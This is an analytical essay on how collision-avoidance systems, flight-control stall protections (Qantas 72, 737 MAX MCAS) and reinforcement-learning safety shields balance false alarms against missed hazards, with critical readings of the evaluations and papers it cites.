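Raising the alert cost from 2 to 10 delays the alert by one step. Pilots then receive an alert in 10% of these encounters instead of all of them, but the chance of a near-collision rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

If *p* is the probability of a collision course, alerting now has the lower expected cost when *p* exceeds *c*/(*c* + 40), where *c* is the cost of an alert. This threshold is 4.8% for an alert cost of 2 and 20% for an alert cost of 10, and a higher threshold means that the system accepts more risk before alerting. If the system had to choose between alerting now and never alerting, as in the simple cost-based rule, the threshold for an alert cost of 10 would be about 2%. It is ten times higher here because the system can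 look again before deciding.

The cost of a reversal can also delay an alert. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may not yet be clear which will end up higher. Suppose one early alert in five sends the pilot the wrong way, and a reversal has a cost of 20. This adds 4 to the expected cost of alerting now, so waiting has the lower expected cost even when an alert itself has a cost of only 2. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same effect in a simplified version of ACAS X, where the best policy for aircraft at nearly the same altitude was to delay the alert. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, which has no such delay.

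The penalty for strengthening an instruction counts against a first instruction so gentle that the pilot will probably have to climb or descend faster later. Alerts also depend on the assumed reaction time. The simplified model, in which every pilot took exactly 5 seconds to respond, issued no new alerts in the last 5 seconds because they could not help. The full model allows for a range of reaction times, including very short ones, so a late alert can still be worthwhile.

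### ACAS X compared with TCAS II

Kochenderfer and colleagues evaluated the two systems on four kinds of encounter:

- more than 100,000 real encounters, replayed from US radar recordings;
- random encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, which supply enough near-collisions to estimate the risk;
- simulations of particular procedures, such as parallel approaches, some with deliberate errors by pilots or controllers;
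- rare and difficult encounters designed as stress tests.

Kochenderfer and colleagues measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. TCAS removed about 91% of the risk and ACAS X about 95%, so ACAS X cut the risk that remained with TCAS by nearly half. They give this reduction as 47% in one sentence and 54% in another, but the published ratios support the lower figure.

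ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, although the result varied with the type of encounter:

| Encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Intended vertical separation of 500 feet | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Intended vertical separation of 1,000 feet | 2,023 | 444 |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

In one encounter where the aircraft were meant to pass 500 feet apart, TCAS issued an instruction to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, changed it to a climb two seconds later and then to a level-off. ACAS X waited nine seconds longer than TCAS and issued a single instruction, "Do not descend", which probably matched what the crew already planned to do.

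The increase on parallel approaches shows how much the table depends on its model. Kochenderfer and colleagues had not modelled these approaches explicitly, so the optimisation did not allow for two aircraft that deliberately fly close together on separate paths. The table gives the lowest-cost action for the modelled traffic, which may not be the lowest-cost one in real traffic.

Two features of the evaluation may have favoured ACAS X. Engineers adjusted it over six rounds using the same four sets of encounters on which they assessed it, so the final scores do not come from fresh data. The radar recordings also covered only encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, so replaying them can show which alerts ACAS X would remove, but not which alerts it would add in other encounters.

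During these rounds, a team of experts reviewed each version and set targets for the next, such as fewer reversals. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson write that the initial aims were greater safety and fewer alerts, and that the focus then shifted towards advisories that also suit pilots and normal operations.

Later FAA studies found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The safety gain is smaller than in 2012 and the reduction in alerts is larger. This could be because the later tuning gave more weight to avoiding false alarms, or because the simulated encounters differed.

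The technical standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but no airline was flying with it when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and no rule requires airlines to replace TCAS.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was about to land when the aircraft collided at about 278 feet above sea level.

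The jet had TCAS II, which does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during descent, or below 1,100 feet during a climb. The pilots received only a traffic advisory, 19 seconds before the collision. It did not give the helicopter's position, so they would have had to check the display before looking outside. Their airline, following FAA guidance, forbade them to manoeuvre based on a traffic advisory alone. The helicopter had no TCAS.

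The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to notice an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and manoeuvre. That would have left the jet's crew about six seconds to spare if they had immediately started looking in the right place. The NTSB thought it unlikely that they could carry out a focused search.

According to Wagner's (2026) presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, TCAS worked as designed. Its designers had accepted the altitude limits to reduce nuisance alerts. With the equipment then available, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these alerts, but nobody lowered the limits. Such a limit is equivalent to setting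 the alert cost in the cost table so high that no risk of collision can justify a resolution advisory.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS and ACAS X, simulated the encounter with different equipment. It ran each version at least 100 times with varying errors in the position data, and counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and followed every resolution advisory, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to any later ones after 3 seconds.

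| Simulated equipment | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, with the jet's TCAS limits unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS. With those limits, it would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, as Wagner reports, but no instruction to climb or descend. Better calculations alone would therefore have helped little unless the crew had used the extra seconds to find the helicopter.

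The simulations are good evidence that the limits removed a useful protection in this encounter. They do not show how many false alarms a 300-foot limit would cause, because they replayed only an encounter that ended in a collision. An unnecessary climb at that height would make a crew abandon a landing. The transponder's ground signal prevents false alarms about aircraft waiting to depart, but not about helicopters that pass safely beneath an approach path. Choosing a new limit would also require replaying many normal landings and counting the alerts.

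The NTSB also simulated a cockpit display that uses the positions other aircraft broadcast by radio. It would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, each time giving the helicopter's direction and distance. The display does not tell pilots how to avoid a collision, and no approved version existed for that model of jet. But the earlier warnings would have given the crew a much better chance of spotting the helicopter.

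A separate alarm did go off in the control tower, about 20 seconds before the collision. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller asked the helicopter crew within two seconds of the alarm whether they had the jet in sight. They said they did, and he approved their request to keep clear of it by sight. He had also told them to pass behind the jet, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked those words. The controller could use the time after the alarm only by getting the helicopter crew to act. The NTSB identified many other problems that night, including the design of the helicopter route, heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other, and the controller's workload.

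### False alerts at the same airport

Five weeks later, TCAS issued a series of false alerts to aircraft near the same airport. A letter from U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025) cites an FAA briefing that reported ten false resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. The FAA had analysed radio signals in the area and traced the alerts to a Secret Service anti-drone system at a nearby military site. According to the FAA, the Secret Service had operated the system outside the agreed limits.

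At a Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the alerts of 1 March on anti-drone tests by the Navy and the Secret Service in the frequency band that TCAS uses. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this, FlightGlobal reports. The Secret Service denied testing on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The agencies disagreed about who was responsible, but the FAA's account is strong evidence that radio interference caused the alerts.

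These false alarms came from corrupted input, so a different time threshold might not have prevented them. If resolution advisories were allowed down to 300 feet, as proposed, similar interference could trigger false instructions to crews who were closer to the ground and had less time to check them.

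## Flight-control protections that fired on false sensor data

A false TCAS instruction usually has no effect on the aircraft until a pilot acts on it. Some flight-control software moves the control surfaces itself, so a false alarm makes the aircraft manoeuvre without pilot action. In 2008 an Airbus A330 dived twice because one of its data units sent false readings. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

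In all three cases the false readings were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift, but only up to a critical value. Beyond that, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. A stall protection does this automatically when the measured angle exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold makes it activate less readily.

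The basic rule assigns the same loss, C, to every intervention. That doesn't fit here, because a push that does little harm when a stall is coming can injure or kill people in level flight. Let B be the loss that a correct push averts, F the loss that an unneeded push causes, and p the probability that a stall is coming. Pushing has the lower expected loss when pB > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F/(F + B). The threshold is 50% if F equals B and 99% if F is 99 times B.

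A high reading from one sensor may not justify that much confidence, because stalls are so rare that most high readings may be false. Designers can make the reading more reliable or reduce F by limiting what the controller may do.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send intermittent false values, or spikes. These units supply the flight-control computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), concludes that the faulty unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The investigators never found what triggered this.

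Two minutes later, the computers moved the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail) 10° in the nose-down direction. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The vertical acceleration reached −0.8 g, enough to throw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt into the ceiling. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft lost another 400 feet in a second, milder one.

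At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Another 39 received hospital treatment according to the report's summary, or 41 according to its table of injuries. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

### How the second spike got through

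Only one of the three units was faulty, so the median of the three angles would have stayed correct. Airbus used the median for most measurements but not for this one. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the software rejected the correct one.

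Airbus then rewrote the software to use the average of sensors 1 and 2, with a limit on how fast that average could change. The computers still compared all three sensors 25 times a second, and they applied these rules:

- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a sensor stayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, the computers ignored its data unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
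- When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers accepted the current average of the two sensors for one sample, without checking it against the median or limiting the change.

A single spike shorter than a second therefore did no harm. Two spikes could get through if the second was present at the moment the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with this sequence:

| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle used by the computers |
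|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Back to normal | 2.3° | Starts to fall slowly from 26° |

At 26°, the stall protection moved the elevator by 4°, and a function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6°. The second spike ended about 0.4 seconds after the hold did, but the limit on the rate of change made the angle in use fall so slowly that both functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds. A larger spike would have caused a gentler dive, because the computers would have switched off the stall protection at an angle above 30°.

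The computers used the unchecked sample to prevent missed detections. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could rely on a stored angle during a rapid manoeuvre. If the computers could have started another hold without first taking a new reading, a run of spikes could have kept them from detecting a real stall.

The A330 has three primary flight-control computers, each with two channels that check each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, and every channel received the same spikes. After the first dive, a different computer took over and commanded the second dive.

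In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. It identified only one possible cause, a simultaneous failure of two data units, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The unit involved in this case had already malfunctioned in September 2006, when it produced false stall warnings over 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path.

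By the end of 2009, the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with one such accident. The ATSB put the rate at less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a failure classed as "hazardous". But a 95% interval based on a single event runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the record is compatible with the limit but does not show that the design met it.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a dive. Airbus then rewrote the software again. The new version still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

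### MCAS and the two 737 MAX accidents

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a handling aid, although it acts on the same measurement as a stall protection. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow (FAA, 2020). MCAS made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tail, to push the nose down. It was active only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up.

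One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, at 0.27° per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor kept giving a false high reading, three features combined to make the error grow:

- The pilots could stop MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. Releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed again.
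- Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it then was, with no limit on the total.
- A displaced stabiliser is more powerful than the elevators, so after several pushes the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

Each correction the pilots made restarted the system. If they reversed only 1° of each 2.5° push, the stabiliser would be 1.5° out of position after one cycle and 4.5° after three.

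On Lion Air Flight 610, the false reading came from a replacement sensor. Bellamy (2019) reports that a repair shop had miscalibrated it by 21° and that the airline's maintenance staff had not noticed. The aircraft took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed less than 12 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew used cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, and flew on to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could identify and handle it. On 7 November it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The two flights were weak support for relying on pilots, because only one of the crews had coped with the fault.

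Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to the FAA, flight data from both accidents show the failure of a single sensor, followed by stabiliser movements and cockpit warnings that the crews could not manage. The FAA wrote this in November 2020, before the Ethiopian investigation had finished, so it relied on preliminary and interim reports for that accident.

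In line with FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding, in their final report, that the assumptions about the crew's response, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations, turned out to be incorrect".

### What Boeing changed

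MCAS now compares readings from the aircraft's two existing angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5°. Boeing chose this limit to allow for the sensors' normal tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A lower limit would catch more false readings but would also disable MCAS more often when nothing was wrong. The 21° error on the Lion Air aircraft was nearly four times the limit.

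MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. It now resets when the angle has fallen well below the threshold, not when a pilot releases the trim switches. It can move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5° in total each time, and it stops altogether if the stabiliser passes a position beyond which the control column might not be enough to control the aircraft.

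These changes mean that MCAS will sometimes be unavailable when the angle of attack really is high. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that this matters little, because MCAS is useful but pilots don't need it to fly the aircraft. The FAA still requires MCAS or an equivalent, since the aircraft would otherwise break the rules on how the controls must feel. Both positions imply that a miss is far less harmful than the accidents were, so it makes sense to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false activations.

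### Agreement between sensors

A controller that acts only when at least two of three sensors agree will trigger falsely if two or three of them give false high readings. If each sensor independently has a probability p of giving a false high reading at any one check, the probability of a false trigger is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. Similarly, if each sensor independently has a probability q of failing to show a real high angle, the probability of a miss is 3q² − 2q³.

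With p and q both equal to 0.001, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False triggers per million safe checks | Misses per million checks with a real high angle |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 3 | 3 |
| Both of two must agree | 1 | 1,999 |

A two-of-three vote reduces both errors whenever p and q are below one half. It still misses some real high angles that one sensor alone would have caught, because the other two failed to detect them. Requiring two sensors to agree, which is close to what MCAS now does, nearly doubles the misses of a single sensor, because a miss by either one keeps the controller from acting. The extra misses are tolerable for a handling aid, but a protection against real stalls needs a third sensor more.

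The table no longer holds if the sensors share a fault. Suppose one false reading in twenty comes from a cause that affects all three sensors at once. The vote then produces about 53 false triggers per million checks instead of 3, and adding sensors cannot bring the figure below 50. Shared faults can also cause misses, because two sensors that wrongly read low will outvote one that is right.

The A340 test flight shows how this can happen, since two sensors in nearly the same place met the same disturbed air. The new comparison would also miss the error if a repair shop miscalibrated both of a 737 MAX's sensors by 21°. Learned detectors trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes, so combining two of them may help less than the formula predicts.

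### Persistence, limited authority and pilot override

A controller can also wait to see whether a high reading lasts. When an A330 is below 500 feet, its stall protection acts only after the angle of attack has exceeded the threshold for 2 seconds. At 25 checks a second, that takes 50 high readings in a row. The second spike on Qantas 72 spanned only about ten readings after the hold ended. The computers would also have rejected a faulty unit after 1 second, so spikes from one unit could not have triggered the protection below 500 feet.

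Requiring a high reading to persist before the protection acts reduces lead time. If the real angle of attack is rising by 3° a second, it climbs another 6° during a two-second wait, and the protection may act too late or not at all. Waiting also doesn't filter out a constant error such as the one on Lion Air 610, which would have outlasted any wait.

Other filters check for physically implausible readings. The ATSB lists several that could have stopped the spikes on Qantas 72, including limits on how fast each sensor's reading may change and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch. These filters would cause more missed hazards in a violent manoeuvre or gust, when a true reading can change as abruptly as a false one. A simple range check would have missed most of the spikes, because their values were within the range the data unit could send.

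A cap on authority reduces the harm each false alarm can do, but not the number of false alarms. The 10° elevator movement on Qantas 72 was close to the most that the two functions could command together, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. In the formula F/(F + B), a smaller F lowers the threshold, so a controller with less authority can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But the cap may also reduce B, because the controller can detect a real stall and still fail to prevent it if that takes a stronger push than the cap allows. A limit of one activation per event has a similar effect when the first push is too small.

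A pilot who overrides a correct intervention causes a miss, and this is more likely after false alarms. On Qantas Flight 72, false stall and overspeed warnings continued until the end of the flight, and the ATSB thought the repeated messages would have made the crew less willing to trust the aircraft's systems. The crew might have mistaken a real stall warning at that point for another fault.

An override reduces the harm from a false alarm only if pilots also have the time and information to use it. The Qantas captain responded promptly, but his sidestick had no effect until the computers' nose-down push was nearly over. He could have prevented the dive by switching off the faulty unit's air data, but he received no message instructing him to do so, and the ATSB judged that few crews would have done it in the two minutes available.

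The 737 MAX pilots could stop each push, but the pushes would resume unless they also used the cut-out switches. These turned off the electric motor, so the pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Because of concerns that this had required too much force in the accidents, the FAA had Boeing measure the forces before the aircraft returned to service. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

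## Reinforcement-learning controllers that tighten limits before a forecast change

Engineers fixed the limits in the A330 and 737 MAX protections before the aircraft flew, but a controller that guards a learning system may have to change its limits while it runs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent uses rewards to improve its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Most methods model the world as a Markov decision process, as ACAS X does, and assume that its transition probabilities stay the same, but in traffic they change. A merge that is safe among patient drivers may cause a collision among aggressive ones, so an agent that learned among patient drivers may have accidents while it adapts.

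*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes ASASC-NS, a controller that forecasts how much conditions will change. If the forecast change is larger than those from which the agent has safely recovered in the past, the controller restricts the agent's actions before the change arrives.

### How ASASC-NS sets its limit

At each step, the controller does the following:

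1. A neural network reads a window of recent states and actions and summarises them as a list of numbers, the context. This represents conditions such as traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise.
2. A second network forecasts the context 10 updates ahead.
3. The controller computes the predicted displacement A, the straight-line distance between the present context and the forecast one.
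4. It divides A by the recovery capacity C, which is in the same units.
5. If A/C is above 1, it lowers the limit on predicted cost by a fixed slope times (A/C − 1). Otherwise it keeps the nominal limit.
6. A shield estimates the cost of the agent's chosen action from the collision risk, the gaps to other vehicles and the time to collision. If the cost exceeds the limit, the shield substitutes the lowest-cost permitted action, or a cautious fallback if it finds none.

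Raising C or the cost limit makes the controller less strict. With C = 1, A = 1.8, a nominal limit of 0.5 and a slope of 0.2, the limit falls to 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. The shield then blocks an action with a predicted cost of 0.4, which it would normally allow. If A reached 3.5, the limit would be zero, and above that the shield would use the fallback at every step.

The ratio can also change what the agent learns. While A/C is above 1, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to both the excess and the action's predicted cost. With a weight of 1, the penalty for the action in the example is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The shield acts at once, but the penalty affects behaviour only as the agent learns from it.

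A measures change, whether or not that change is dangerous. The first network learns contexts that help predict the next state, so a harmless rise in sensor noise could produce the same A as a dangerous rise in aggressive driving, causing a false alarm. A serious hazard could also produce only a small change in A and be missed.

### Calibrating the recovery capacity

The method sets C using shifts from past training runs. For each shift, it records the predicted displacement and the average violation rate over the next 1,000 steps. A shift counts as recoverable if that rate is no higher than a tolerated level. C is a chosen quantile of the predicted displacements of the recoverable shifts.

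Suppose there were ten recoverable shifts, with displacements of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. If C is the 50% quantile of these displacements, it equals 1.0, and a forecast displacement of 1.8 makes the controller tighten the limit. If C is the 90% quantile, it equals 1.8, so the ratio of the forecast displacement to C is exactly 1 and the controller does nothing. A lower quantile brings earlier intervention and more false alarms, while a higher one misses more of the shifts that the agent cannot handle. Tomashevskiy gives no number for the quantile, but describes it as "conservative" in the main text and "high" in the appendix. A high quantile would make the controller laxer.

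The calculation also ignores every shift from which the agent did not recover. If the training runs contained another 90 shifts with a displacement of 1.8, all followed by frequent violations, C would stay the same. At the 90% quantile, the controller would still treat a displacement of 1.8 as safe, although the agent had failed after 90 of 91 such shifts.

Calibrating on the failures would avoid this. Luo and colleagues' method for capping the miss rate would intervene at the smallest displacement that had led to a failure, but its guarantee holds only if the new shift is exchangeable with the old ones. That condition is less likely to hold for a learning agent, because its ability to recover changes as it learns. The rule would also intervene very often if even a few small shifts had led to failures.

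### The merging-traffic experiment

Tomashevskiy tested ASASC-NS on a simulated car merging onto a highway. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. Each variant ran for 20,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds. At every step, traffic conditions had a 0.5 chance of changing. Violations were collisions, gaps that were too small and times to collision that were too short.

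The experiment used three measures:

- **Early violations** are the share of steps with a violation in the 1,000 steps after a switch, averaged over all switches.
- **Peak risk** is the highest share in any 1,000 consecutive steps.
- **Tail violations** are the share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a switch.

| Variant | Early violations | Peak risk | Tail violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.0690 ± 0.0069 | 0.0840 ± 0.0039 | 0.0698 ± 0.0054 |
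| Reward penalty only | 0.0560 ± 0.0218 | 0.0415 ± 0.0267 | 0.0598 ± 0.0054 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 ± 0.0118 | 0.0335 ± 0.0167 | 0.0308 ± 0.0064 |
| Full method | 0.0440 ± 0.0103 | 0.0535 ± 0.0098 | 0.0402 ± 0.0031 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The full method reduced early violations by 36%, and the shield alone had the lowest peak risk and tail violations. The two variants' intervals for early violations overlap widely, so the experiment does not establish that adding the penalty to the shield helps. The evidence that the shield reduces tail violations is stronger, since the shield cut them by more than half and the intervals are far apart.

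The peak-risk figures do not fit the published definitions. Peak risk is the maximum over all 1,000-step windows, including the early ones, so it cannot be lower than the early rate, which is an average over the early windows. Yet the shield alone has a peak risk of 0.0335 and an early rate of 0.0510, and the penalty-only variant's peak risk is also below its early rate. At least one column must come from a different calculation, so the shield's lead on peak risk is in doubt.

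The experiment also lacks a fixed-limit shield for comparison. The ASASC-NS shield blocks actions above the nominal limit even when A/C is below 1, as a fixed-limit shield would, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from tightening the limit.

### A switch every two steps

With a 0.5 chance of switching at each step, conditions last two steps on average, and a 1,000-step "early" window contains about 500 switches. A whole run has about 10,000 switches, so the early windows cover almost all of it and their average is close to the overall violation rate. The tail measure leaves out the first 3,000 steps, when the agent has had the least training. The difference between the early and tail measures therefore reflects progress in training more than recovery from a switch. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that other switches fall within the windows and does not claim to measure recovery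 from an isolated one.

The same problem affects C, because the method measures recovery over 1,000 steps. If the calibration runs switched equally often, about 500 later shifts also affected whether a shift counted as recoverable.

The switching is also memoryless: the chance of a change at the next step is the same however long the present conditions have lasted. A forecaster therefore cannot predict when the next change will come. With switches this frequent, it can predict little more than average conditions 10 updates ahead. A would then mostly measure how unusual the present conditions are. Driving more cautiously in unusual traffic may be sensible, but it does not require a forecast.

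Tomashevskiy repeated the test with lower chances of switching, down to 1% per step. At every setting, the full method had fewer early violations than the unprotected agent, by varying amounts. Even at 1%, a 1,000-step window contains about 10 switches. A clearer test would use isolated changes with advance signs, such as traffic that gets heavier before a junction, and count how often the controller tightened its limit in time.

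### How much the forecast adds

The ASASC-NS paper gives no false-trigger rate, so readers can't tell how often the controller tightened the limit when the agent would have coped without it. The paper also doesn't report task return, the total reward the agent earned, which matters because a car that stayed back and never merged could avoid most violations while failing at its task.

Some evidence on reward comes from LILAC+, an earlier system that Tomashevskiy (2026) describes in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*. It combines a similar ratio with two other ways of adapting limits. One changes the required gaps to suit the predicted traffic, and the other spreads a budget of permitted violations over the remaining steps. In the same merging task, under strong changes, it gave these results:

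| Limits | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations but also a third of the reward. Adaptive limits removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and another 8% of the reward. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation causes. LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do.

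A later system separates the effect of the forecast from that of the other parts. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, keeps conditions constant within each episode, one complete attempt at the task, and changes them only between episodes. With a 30% chance of a change each time, the collision rates were:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
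|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed limit | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Limit based on present context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Limit based on forecast context | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Forecast plus an allowance for its error | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Using the forecast instead of the present context reduced the collision rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Adding an allowance for error reduced it by another 1.8 points. To make this allowance, the controller uses conformal calibration to compute a range of plausible contexts and accepts an action only if it appears safe across a sample of them. Tomashevskiy did not test such an allowance without a forecast, so it might work nearly as well around the present context. The full version also earned the most reward, which suggests that its interventions did not seriously impede driving, but the paper leaves measuring their frequency to future work.

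### Graded against all-or-nothing intervention

ASASC-NS tightens its limit by degrees, but its shield still either lets an action through or replaces it. *AutoSafe*, a controller that Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blends the agent's action with one from a safe controller that engineers have designed in advance:

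executed action = (1 − w) × agent's action + w × safe action

Engineers use a model of the machine to work out a safe region, within which AutoSafe's safe controller can keep the machine from violating a limit. AutoSafe does not forecast changes in conditions. The weight is w = (e^(k(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^k − 1), where m is a safety margin that is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary, and k controls how abruptly the intervention grows. The agent learns k along with its policy, within a range from 1 to 25.

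| Safety margin m | Weight if k = 1 | Weight if k = 5 | Weight if k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low k makes intervention early and gentle, while a high k makes it nearly an all-or-nothing switch. Blending also reduces the random variation the agent uses to explore, so the agent experiments less near the boundary. When the margin reaches zero, the safe controller takes over completely.

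Cao and colleagues designed the blend because abrupt interventions can disrupt learning. If a shield replaces every unsafe proposal with the same safe action, the agent sees the same result whichever it proposed, so it learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. They demonstrated this on a cart that must balance a pole. The safe controller steered towards the centre of the track, while the task rewarded the agent for balancing the pole at a target up to 20 centimetres away. With all-or-nothing switching, the agent needed fewer interventions at first, but for targets 10 and 20 centimetres off centre the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the agent's estimates of future reward became unstable. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the safe controller.

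An unneeded intervention therefore does extra harm in a system that is still learning, because it can make later actions worse. The C in the cost rule would have to include this harm.

Both methods also have a threshold, from 0 to 1, that sets how much of the safe region to keep in reserve; higher values are stricter. Cao and colleagues tried five values on four simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. The next table gives each method's best average return among the settings that produced no violations.

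| Task | Blended | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 477.7 | 430.5 |
| Controlling blood glucose with insulin | −131.2 | −124.0 |
| Flying a quadcopter to a target | 740.8 | 22.7 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground | 2,015.2 | 1,969.6 |

Blending was far better on the quadcopter and somewhat better on the cart, while all-or-nothing switching was slightly better on the glucose task. The difference for the walking robot was small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 758 for blending and 427 for switching). The results support graded intervention for some machines, but not as a general rule.

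The effect of a stricter threshold on return also varied by task. At a threshold of 0, blending averaged one violation per run on both the quadcopter and the walking robot. Raising the threshold to 0.5 eliminated the violations. The quadcopter's return rose from 498 to 741, but the robot's fell by 42%. The paper's main comparison uses the 0.5 results for these two tasks, although the appendix gives 0 as the default.

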